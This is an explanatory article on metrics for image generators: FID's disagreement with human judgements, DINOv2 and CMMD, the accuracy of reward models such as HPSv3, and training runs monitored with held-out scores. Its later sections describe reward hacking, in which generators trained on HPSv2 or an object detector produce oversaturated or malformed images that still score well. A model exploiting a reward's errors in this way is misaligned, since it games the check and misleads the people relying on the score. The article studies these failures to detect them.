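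Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger untimed test. They collected 207,000 answers from 1,036 paid participants on 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedroom photographs or the FFHQ portrait collection. Each participant judged images from a single model. After 40 practice trials, they saw 200 pictures one at a time, half of them real, and labelled each "real" or "fake". They learned the correct answer each time and earned a small bonus for each right one. The human error rate is the share of the 200 answers that were wrong, including real photographs called fake.

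These are the ImageNet results, ordered from best FID to worst. DiT appears twice, the second time with stronger guidance, which makes images more typical of their class and less varied.

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
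| ADMG | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| MaskGIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

All six diffusion models fooled people more often than any of the other five models did, but the FID ranking mixes the two groups. The model with the second-best FID made the least convincing images, and the one with the worst FID made the most convincing. Lower FID is supposed to mean better images, so FID should correlate negatively with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, but the correlation is 0.37. Without strongly guided DiT it is about zero, so FID was uninformative on these models rather than inversely related to human judgement.

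Diffusion models also fooled people most often on CIFAR-10 and the bedrooms. The only diffusion model tested on the portraits did no better than the GANs. Stein and colleagues conclude that FID gives diffusion models unfairly poor scores.

Part of the gap may come from GANs whose FID overstates the quality of their images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had suspected this of generators trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier, and the new votes support that suspicion. Two portrait generators, InsGen and Projected-GAN, had the same FID of 3.46, but people misjudged 25.5% of pictures in the InsGen test and only 12.0% in the test of Projected-GAN, which was trained with such a classifier. StyleGAN-XL builds on the same technique. Nobody had set out to attack FID in these cases, but it still had some influence on the models because Stein and colleagues used the saved versions and settings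 with the lowest published FID.

### Could FID be right to disagree?

FID reflects both the realism and the variety of a set of pictures, while the human error rate reflects only realism. The diffusion models could therefore have worse FID scores because their pictures were less varied. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. For a set of 100 pictures, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common. They calculated the score separately for each ImageNet class, because a generator can cover all 1,000 classes while producing nearly identical pictures within each one.

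Variety did not explain the FID ranking. GigaGAN, for example, fell further short of the training photographs' variety than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than all but one of the diffusion models. A weakness of this test is that the Vendi scores used to measure variety came from DINOv2 features, and Stein and colleagues go on to recommend DINOv2 as the extractor. If DINOv2 overstates the variety of diffusion models, both results would be wrong in the same direction.

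Stein and colleagues also checked whether participants had called pictures fake merely because they were unusual, which would penalise a varied generator. They found no sign that people mistook unusual real photographs for fakes more often than typical ones. The most realistic ImageNet models did not seem to be copying training images either. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT's pictures closely reproduced one.

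### Replacing the features or the formula

Stein and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance with nine extractors and recommend DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. One reason is that heat maps of the regions that most affect each distance often missed the face for Inception, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found, or covered a single object in a bedroom, while those for DINOv2 covered the main objects and the overall structure. DINOv2 distances also agreed much better with the human error rates. Changing the formula but not the extractor made little difference to the rankings, so they attribute FID's disagreement with human judgements to Inception rather than to the use of means and covariances.

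Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP features and a formula called maximum mean discrepancy. The formula starts from a similarity between two feature vectors x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is

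average k within the real set + average k within the generated set − 2 × average k between the sets

CMMD multiplies this by 1,000. The formula can detect differences that don't appear in means and covariances. In the earlier example, the Fréchet distance between a bell curve and values of −1 and +1 was zero. With σ = 1, the three averages for that example are about 0.577, 0.568 and 0.551, so the formula gives 0.044.

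*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) compares these metrics with the human error rates that Stein and colleagues reported. The table gives the correlations, where −1 is ideal and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Metric | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Portraits (FFHQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96* | 0.37 | −0.11 | −0.59 |
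| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | −0.98* | −0.76* | −0.94* | −0.50 |
| CMMD | −0.96* | −0.67* | −0.98* | −0.20 |

DINOv2 and CMMD are much better than FID on ImageNet and bedrooms, but neither beats it on portraits. With only nine portrait generators, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.67 to be significant, so we can't tell from these figures which of the three is best there. Maximum mean discrepancy on DINOv2 features reached −0.79 on portraits but fell to −0.46 on ImageNet. With so few models, it's hard to say whether the formula matters or the differences are noise.

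*GICDM* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different group of metrics. Almost none of them correlated significantly with human error rates when computed on Inception features, and no significant correlations appeared for portraits. But the paper uses the same votes from 2023, so it isn't independent confirmation. Stein and colleagues also picked DINOv2 partly because it agreed with those votes, so its agreement would probably be somewhat lower on new models.

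For their own metric, Ristori and colleagues train a new classifier for each generator instead of using a fixed extractor. The classifier learns to separate the generator's pictures from real ones, and the metric combines its accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect its decisions. The metric correlates significantly with human error rates on all four datasets, with a correlation of −0.90 on portraits. Training a classifier for every generator is slow, so they don't recommend the metric for repeated checks during development.

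### Which picture do you prefer?

People who use a text-to-image generator usually care less about whether a picture would pass for a photograph than about whether they like it. Their preferences can diverge from FID because of guidance, a setting that trades variety for fidelity to the prompt. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

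guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w = 1, this is just the estimate with the prompt. In an idealised account, a guided generator produces each picture with a probability proportional to

(probability without a prompt) × (probability of the prompt, given the picture)^w

Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common without a prompt, but the prompt is twice as probable for the first kind. The generator then makes twice as many of the first kind at w = 1, eight times as many at w = 3, and 512 times as many at w = 9, where the second kind has almost disappeared.

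Strong guidance makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. People judging single pictures see only the closer match, while the loss of variety worsens FID. If guidance lowers the standard deviation of a feature from 1 to 0.5 and moves its mean by 0.5, the Fréchet distance for that feature rises from 0 to 0.5, even if every picture is good.

In Stein and colleagues' study, raising DiT's guidance scale w from 1.5 to 4 increased the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, but worsened FID from 2.80 to 17.24. The Vendi score per class, a measure of diversity, fell from 14.17 to 5.61, compared with 15.93 for real photographs. The worse FID correctly reflected that the set of pictures had moved away from the real ones, but it was a misleading guide to how realistic each picture looked.

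In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) compared FID with human preferences. They took 100 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and made nine pictures for each, using three generators at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Friends and colleagues ranked the nine pictures, which gave each combination of generator and scale a win rate. To get win rates from FID, the researchers awarded every comparison to the combination with the lower score. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was −0.900, so FID ranked the combinations in almost the reverse of the human order. For PickScore, the researchers' own reward model, the correlation with the human win rates was 0.917.

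Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance is the cause, because higher scales tend to give vivid pictures that people like but look less like COCO photographs. Users of their web app usually preferred pictures made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3, which fits this explanation. But each generator appears at the same three scales, so guidance alone could produce most of the negative correlation. The result therefore doesn't show that FID would rank different generators backwards if they all used the same guidance.

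Other comparisons suggest that guidance only partly explains the disagreement between FID and human judgements. *SDXL* (2023) plots FID over a range of guidance scales for three versions of Stable Diffusion. The newest, SDXL, had the worst FID, although people clearly preferred its pictures. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), CogView2 had the best FID but came third when people rated fidelity, and Stable Diffusion came first.

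Jayasumana and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled preference test. They compared pictures from Muse, a generator that refines its pictures in steps, with pictures from the same model stopped early to make them worse. Both versions used the same 1,633 prompts and random seeds, so the paired pictures had the same content and differed mainly in finish. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the full version in 92.5% of pairs and the early-stopped version in 6.9%. Lower scores are better on both CMMD and FID. The full version had the better CMMD score (0.721 against 0.951), but the early-stopped version had the better FID score (18.42 against 21.40).

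Because the content matched, a difference in variety is an unlikely explanation. Still, the test compared only two versions of one model. The researchers report that FID was better for every early-stopped version they tried, so choosing any of them would have produced a conflict. The test shows that FID can contradict a nearly unanimous human judgement, but not how often this happens.

### What researchers report now

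*CADMA* (2026) still describes FID as the dominant benchmark in image generation, and Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, use it as a main measure of whether combining several diffusion models improves their images. But many researchers now report other distances alongside it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), for example, adds the DINOv2 distance and CMMD, and Yang and colleagues' FDr6 averages over six extractors.

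The newer metrics can lose their independence, as FID did. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion* treats CMMD as the more independent check for one of its generators because that generator produces images in a space built from DINOv2 features. For that generator on COCO, the paper's method had the best DINOv2 distance, but two alternatives had a better CMMD.

*CADMA* points out that CMMD, like FID, combines realism and variety into one number, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved. Researchers who train models on rewards therefore often measure variety separately. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes a common method, which is to generate several pictures for a prompt and average the perceptual distance between every pair. This average falls towards zero if post-training has made the pictures nearly identical.

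### A worse FID after training on preferences

A person can judge a picture to be fake and still prefer it to others. Kirstain and colleagues argue that image generation is mainly used to make fiction, which no camera can capture. One of their users asked for "A panda bear as a mad scientist", and anyone would call the resulting picture fake, however much they liked it. A generator could therefore win every preference comparison without anyone mistaking its images for real photographs.

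Training on preferences can therefore raise a model's FID against photographs without lowering image quality, so a higher FID is not by itself evidence of hacking. A researcher would also need to know whether people prefer the new images to the base model's for the same prompts, and whether the images for each prompt still vary.

A steady or improving FID doesn't rule out damage to the images. Jayasumana and colleagues converted images from Muse into the discrete codes used by the VQGAN network, replaced each code with a random one with a probability of 20%, and converted the codes back into images. The damage was obvious, and CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. But FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, even though nobody had optimised the replacements to lower it.

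## Tests of reward models on fixed sets of human choices

A reward model is trained on people's choices and takes the prompt into account, unlike FID, so it should match human judgement more closely. The usual test uses human choices that were not used to train the model. The model scores both images in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the image people chose gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%.

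### How the main reward models work

The most widely used reward models from 2023 start from networks trained to match images with captions. ImageReward starts from BLIP, which combines image and prompt features inside the network, and a final layer turns the result into a score. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, which turns the image into one list of numbers and the prompt into another. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when the lists, treated as vectors, point in more similar directions.

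Recruited annotators judged roughly 137,000 pairs of images for ImageReward. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) lists 584,000 choices by users of the Pick-a-Pic web app for PickScore and 798,000 choices by annotators for HPSv2. None of these datasets has images from generators much newer than Stable Diffusion 2.

PickScore and HPSv2 minimise a divergence between people's choice and the network's prediction. If p_A and p_B are the target probabilities for the two images, and q_A and q_B are the predicted ones,

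loss = p_A ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B ln(p_B / q_B)

The similarities are multiplied by a constant and then converted to predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula. With a constant of 100, similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 differ by 1 unit, which gives the first image a 73% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chose that image, p_A is 1 and the loss is 0.31, as in ImageReward. The two losses differ only when the annotator was undecided. Both targets are then 0.5, and the loss is zero for equal scores and about 0.12 for a 73% prediction, so training moves the scores closer together.

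HPSv3 replaces both the network and the data. It starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model that reads the image and the prompt together, and adds a small network that converts its features into a score. Ma and colleagues report 1.17 million comparisons in the dataset but also say they trained on 1.5 million. The dataset adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, high-quality photographs, and choices that Midjourney users made among their own pictures. Each of the other new pairs was judged by 9 to 19 annotators, who had qualified by matching professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

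HPSv3 also gives each image a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single score. It predicts the probability that an annotator prefers one image to another by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over both curves. If the means differ by 1, the image with the higher mean has a 73% chance of being preferred when both standard deviations are zero, and about 62% when both are 2. With the larger standard deviations, an annotator's choice of the other image adds 0.97 to the loss instead of 1.31, so a mistaken label affects the scores less.

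Most of HPSv3's improvement came from the larger network. On the test set of its own dataset, HPDv3, a version built on CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy, no better than the older HPSv2. The larger network, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 76.3% with an ordinary loss and 76.9% with a loss that models each score as a bell curve.

### Judges that need no preference training

A vision-language judge is a general model that receives the prompt, both images and instructions, and outputs which image is better. It can check details one by one, such as the number of objects or the spelling of a sign. Its answer can depend on which image comes first, so researchers usually run the comparison twice, swapping the order. A reward model costs less to run and provides a gradient for training, which a judge behind a company's interface does not.

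Some recent scorers combine the two approaches. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and score both images on each criterion from 0 to 4. The image with the higher weighted total wins. Suppose the right number of objects has a weight of 0.6 and good lighting has a weight of 0.4. An image scoring 4 for objects and 2 for lighting gets a total of 3.2, and one scoring 3 and 4 gets 3.4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first image would win by 3.4 to 3.3. The written criteria make each decision easy to inspect, but the weights are still the model's estimate of what people care about.

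### Accuracy on older and newer images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built with newer generators, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, each judged by three professional annotators who did not know which generator made each image. The table shows the results alongside the accuracies Ma and colleagues measured on the test sets of four older or larger collections.

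| Reward model | ImageReward's test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 60.2% |

HPSv2 picks the image people preferred in five out of six pairs from HPDv2, the dataset it was trained on, but does only slightly better than chance on the newest images. General-purpose judges did much better on those images, with Gemini 3 Pro reaching 74.4%, GPT-5 70.5%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 64.1%. In Kan and colleagues' August 2026 comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 74.4%, and the larger version of RubricRM reached 72.0% with only nine billion parameters.

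Preference training still helps a given network. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% as a judge without this training, while UnifiedReward, which adds it to the same network, scored 59.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models fall behind because they were trained on images from older generators.

Kan and colleagues' results on GenAI-Bench, a collection of comparisons from 2024, favour Hu and colleagues' explanation over the possibility that the new test is harder for every scorer. HPSv3 scored 70.9% on GenAI-Bench, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.8% and GPT-5.4 at 64.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, HPSv3 scored 60.2%, behind the two judges at 70.8% and 67.5%. Greater difficulty alone would probably not reverse the order.

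Judges also have trouble with some newer prompts. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports accuracy by prompt source. Judges were least accurate on prompts from WISE, which require world knowledge, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 66% across judges.

### How high accuracy could go

People disagree about pictures, so no scorer can match every choice. Ma and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other on average 59.9% of the time for HPDv2 and 76.5% for HPDv3. Yet HPSv3 scored 85.4% on HPDv2, well above the annotators' agreement rate.

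This is possible because the labels in HPDv2 combine the votes of several people. Suppose each person independently picks the better picture 70% of the time. Two people then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A scorer that always picked the better picture would match one person's choice 70% of the time, but the majority of nine people 90% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy therefore depends on how many votes each label combines, and an accuracy of 70% could be close to the maximum on one test set and poor on another.

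Annotators agreed on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, but only after Hu and colleagues removed the unclear ones. They dropped pairs when the three ratings differed by more than 4 points on a 7-point scale, or when the average was close to the middle. About half of the judged pairs remained. Most of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the annotators on these pairs must come from the model's mistakes, since the annotators rarely disagreed with each other.

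Hu and colleagues had also removed easy pairs beforehand. They had nine vision-language judges compare each pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. A reward model's score of 55% or 60% is therefore for difficult pairs with a clear human winner, and the model would probably score higher on a random sample.

Choosing which pairs to keep in a test set can change a reward model's score as much as improving the model can. Kan and colleagues asked three experts to relabel GenAI-Bench and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. With the models unchanged, HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%.

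### Pictures from the same generator

In over half of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, both pictures come from the same generator. These pairs are harder to judge because a judge can't rely on a general difference in quality between generators. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of text-to-image pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Hu and colleagues give this breakdown only for judges, but it also matters for reward models, because reinforcement learning compares pictures that the same generator made from the same prompt.

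The dataset in *HPSv3++* (2026) contains six pictures per prompt, all generated by Qwen-Image. Annotators picked the best and worst pictures for looks and, separately, for fidelity to the prompt. The resulting reward model, also called HPSv3++, matched human choices on 79.1% of test pairs for looks and 88.1% for fidelity, compared with about 74% on each for HPSv3.

These figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs from one generator, because the best and worst of six pictures differ more than two random ones do. The researchers also discarded pairs on which HPSv3 and a vision-language judge both disagreed with the annotators. Cleaning removed 29% of the pairs judged on looks and 34% of those judged on fidelity. If HPSv3 was wrong on all of the discarded pairs, its accuracy before cleaning was about 53% for looks and 48% for fidelity. The researchers removed some pairs for other reasons,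 such as garbled prompts, so its accuracy before cleaning was likely somewhat higher.

HPSv3++ also reached 86.7% on HPDv3, almost ten points above HPSv3. One reason may be that it estimates how capable an image's generator is, and part of its training teaches it to rank images from different generators. This would help on HPDv3, where many pairs contain images from two different generators, even if the model were no better at judging the pictures themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same stage of training raised accuracy on pairs in which both images came from Qwen-Image.

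### Ranking generators is easier than ranking pictures

A reward model that often misjudges which of two images people prefer can still rank generators well, because averaging over thousands of images cancels errors that don't favour any particular generator. Ma and colleagues used reward models to rank 11 generators on 12,000 prompts and compared each ranking with people's. The rank correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward, where 1 is perfect agreement.

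The generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX.1-dev, so many of the differences between them were large. HPSv2 gave the same average score to three of the strongest, FLUX.1-dev, Infinity and Playground v2.5. A base model and its post-trained version are often just as close, and averaging scores won't cancel errors that the training has exploited.

### Malformed objects

Accuracy on a general test is a poor measure of how well a reward model detects a particular fault. The 202 image pairs from Hong and colleagues isolate one fault, malformation, because the clean and malformed images in each pair share a prompt. For each pair, a reward model gets 1 point if it scores the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scores the malformed image higher. Its accuracy is the average of these points. ImageReward got 133 pairs right and tied on 7, so its accuracy is (133 + 3.5) / 202 =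 0.68.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Counting ties as half correct can give similar scores to reward models with different weaknesses. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gives most pairs the same score because it checks only whether the right objects are present. It seldom favours the malformed image, but training on it does little to remove the fault. HPSv2 never ties, but its score of 53% is consistent with guessing, since the standard error for 202 pairs is about 3.5 percentage points. Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image is without reading the prompt,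 favoured the malformed images more often than chance would easily explain.

In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.2272 and the malformed one 0.2896. This gap is large, because the HPSv2 scores of entire generators often differ by about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues also built their own detector, ArtifactReward, by automatically rewriting the instructions given to a vision-language model until it separated clean images from malformed ones. It scored 0.80 on these pairs. The instructions were derived from about 200 similar examples, so the score may be somewhat inflated, but it shows that a modest-sized model can detect the faults. The information was in the images, but the ordinary reward models gave it too little weight.

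### Rich detail and unfamiliar places

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba et al., 2025) reports another bias, in which reward models built on CLIP and BLIP often gave low scores to richly detailed images that people found attractive. A likely reason is that these models were trained on captions, so details the prompt doesn't mention can make an image seem a worse match. For the prompt "a castle", a plain castle might score higher than one with a market, a river and a storm behind it.

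The images people choose also depend on what they know about the subject. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on images from a Southeast Asian collection. The researchers averaged people's ratings for each image and drew 500 random pairs in which one image had the higher average. HPSv2 scored the higher-rated image above the other in 38.4% of pairs, ImageReward in 39.4%, UnifiedReward in 44.2%, and VisionReward, which combines scores on several aspects of an image, in 46.6%.

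Cahyawijaya and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, unlike Hong and colleagues. UnifiedReward tied on almost half of the malformed-object pairs, so ties alone might explain why it fell below 50% here. Ties can't explain the results for ImageReward and HPSv2, which rarely tie. Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not say whether the images in a pair shared a prompt, and these models learned to compare images that share one. Mixing prompts would add noise, but noise should move accuracy towards 50%, and HPSv2 was about five standard errors below 50%.

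One possible explanation is that the models give higher scores to polished pictures, while raters from the region notice when a dish or a costume is wrong. The test can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate the reasons for people's ratings. Still, for images of this kind, reversing either score's rankings would match the raters' judgments better than using them as they are.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs does not limit the damage in training

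A test set is a sample of the images that existed when it was collected. Training a generator to score highly on a reward model can produce images that no annotator has ever compared. The reward model could rank every pair in the test set correctly and still score these new images very inaccurately.

In the earlier example, a flaw in one image per 1,000 was enough to make selecting from 1,000 images worse than no selection. In a test with 1,000 pairs, about two pairs would contain such an image. An accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, or 14 pairs, so the test would almost certainly miss the flaw.

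Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. A reward model that scores the wrong image 0.01 higher loses as much accuracy as one that scores it 5 higher. The larger error matters far more in training because it can outweigh real differences in quality, so two reward models with the same accuracy can be very different as training targets.

A reward model's biases on ordinary images also don't reliably predict how training will change a generator's images. Ba and colleagues found that richly detailed images scored low, but Clark and colleagues' post-trained model sometimes added ornate detail that the prompt didn't call for. These findings can both be true if unrequested detail usually lowers the score but certain kinds of ornament raise it, because training would push the model toward those kinds.

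*HPSv3++* gives the reward model a second input, how far training has progressed, to help it adapt as the generator changes. As a generator's pictures became more alike in training, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82. With HPSv3++ it rose from 1.23 to 2.67, and the researchers take the rise as a sign that HPSv3++ can still tell good pictures from bad.

The wider spread is weak evidence of that, because the training of HPSv3++ explicitly rewarded spreading the scores out. Raising the stated progress widens the spread even when the images stay the same. Stretching all the scores by the same factor wouldn't change which image ranks higher, and Flow-GRPO would cancel the stretch when it divides by the group's standard deviation. To test the idea properly, researchers would need people's choices between images from late in training.

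### Better reward models still help

Accuracy is still informative. Hu and colleagues used seven vision-language judges to select the best of eight outputs, then scored the selections with separate benchmarks. Judges with higher accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 selected better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator. With GPT-5 as the judge, the generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a benchmark of complex prompts. But choosing among eight outputs is mild optimisation, and the experiment did not include reward models such as HPSv3.

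Ma and colleagues used different reward models to choose among four generators and then refine the chosen picture over several rounds, which is stronger optimisation than a single choice. On 100 prompts, people preferred the images selected with HPSv3 to those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time. HPSv3 was also the more accurate of the two on fixed pairs.

Training results are more mixed. *HPSv3++* compares the two reward models over 500 steps of Flow-GRPO, using GenEval, the object-detector benchmark, as a held-out score. FLUX.1-dev began at 87.0%. With HPSv3 as the reward, it peaked at 89.3% and then fell to 82.5%, while with HPSv3++ it ended at 90.3%. SDXL fell from 86.9% to 80.3% with HPSv3 and to 83.1% with HPSv3++. Qwen-Image finished at about 97% with either, though people preferred the images it produced after training with HPSv3++.

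The better reward model, HPSv3++, did worse on prompt matching. FLUX.1-dev's CLIP score fell from 0.271 to 0.246 with HPSv3++ but only to 0.263 with HPSv3. The researchers also found that more aggressive training settings made reward hacking more likely with both reward models.

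## Training runs watched with scores that were not optimised

A fixed set of image pairs can't include the images that a generator will make after training on a reward model. To see how scores change on those images, researchers save copies of the generator at regular intervals during training, generate images from the same prompts with each copy, and score the images with both the training reward and scores that were not used in training. They then plot the scores against training steps and look for the point where the training reward keeps rising while the other scores level off or fall.

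The curves can also reveal over-optimisation in a generator that ends up better than its base model, because they show when a held-out score rises and then loses part of that gain.

### Proxy and gold scores in language models

The design became well known through an experiment on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of asking people at every step. This model labelled the data on which they trained a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxy and scored the answers with both reward models.

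Their plots show how far optimisation has moved the language model, not how many steps it has taken. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are an answer's probabilities under the new and the original model, and the average is over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and about 0.69 if every answer it gives has become twice as probable. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for the best of 16 and 5.91 for the best of 1,000.

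If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe how the gold score changes from its starting value:

best-of-n: change = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: change = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors overtake the gain sooner. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. This corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more lowers the gold score. For reinforcement learning with an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is about 4.5.

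At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the answers less than best-of-n did, and also over-optimised them less. But a given proxy score corresponded to a similar gold score under either method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to methods that train on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices as the gold score.

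These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but image researchers still use the design and sometimes the word "gold". In the 2022 experiment, the gold score was correct by construction because the gold model had produced the proxy's training labels. In image experiments, the held-out score usually comes from an existing reward model, such as PickScore, which has errors of its own, so when the two scores diverge, either could be wrong.

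### Four rewards on the same generator

Hong and colleagues, who built the test of clean and malformed image pairs, also ran a broad version of this experiment. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of codes, much as a language model generates text, for about 3,000 steps. The rewards were HPSv2; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO.

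Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score but clearly lowered the detector's score and ORM. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPSv2, Aesthetic Score and the image-quality score DeQA. None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore, UnifiedReward or VQAScore, which comes from asking a vision-language model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

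The curves for the HPSv2 run stop at 1,200 steps because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. A collapse in the score being optimised means that training has become unstable, which is a different failure from reward hacking. The evidence for hacking is in the steps before the collapse.

The images changed in ways that match the rewards. The HPSv2 reward led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the detector and ORM rewards led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four rewards led to malformed objects, such as a human body merged with a bear's head. Scores on ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built to detect such faults, did not improve meaningfully in any run.

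When a model is trained on an object detector's score, a fall in a held-out score such as HPSv2 can have two explanations. The detector's score is meant to measure whether the right objects are in the picture, not beauty. Training may produce the right objects in duller pictures, which means the reward omits something people want but the training hasn't exploited an error. Training may also exploit the detector's errors by producing fused or duplicated objects that the detector still counts as correct. Researchers have to look at the images to tell these cases apart.

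Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt (weighted 0.7 in the overall score), realism (0.2) and aesthetic quality (0.1). The table shows the results for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Trained on | 1B overall | 7B overall | 7B consistency | 7B realism | 7B aesthetic quality |
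|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

These results don't fully match the training curves. Only one of the eight trained generators, the 7B model trained on HPSv2, scored below its base model. The 1B model trained on HPSv2 improved a lot, and even its realism rating rose, from 0.355 to 0.452. Its weaker base model may have left more room for real improvement. GPT-4o may also give higher ratings to vivid pictures, as HPSv2 does.

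Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing a trained generator with its base model. If we take the WISE score as the true reward, HPSv2 training counts as hacking on the larger model but not on the smaller one. The result for the larger model depends on how the score weights its three ratings. With equal weights, the trained model would score slightly above its base model, at 0.515 against 0.511.

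Runs that added ArtifactReward to HPSv2 give better evidence of damage. The 7B model's realism rating rose to 0.661 and its overall score to 0.488, although its aesthetic rating fell to 0.582. The 1B model's overall score rose from 0.359 to 0.380. The 1B model trained on HPSv2 alone had therefore improved on its base model by less than it could have, which a comparison with the base model would not show.

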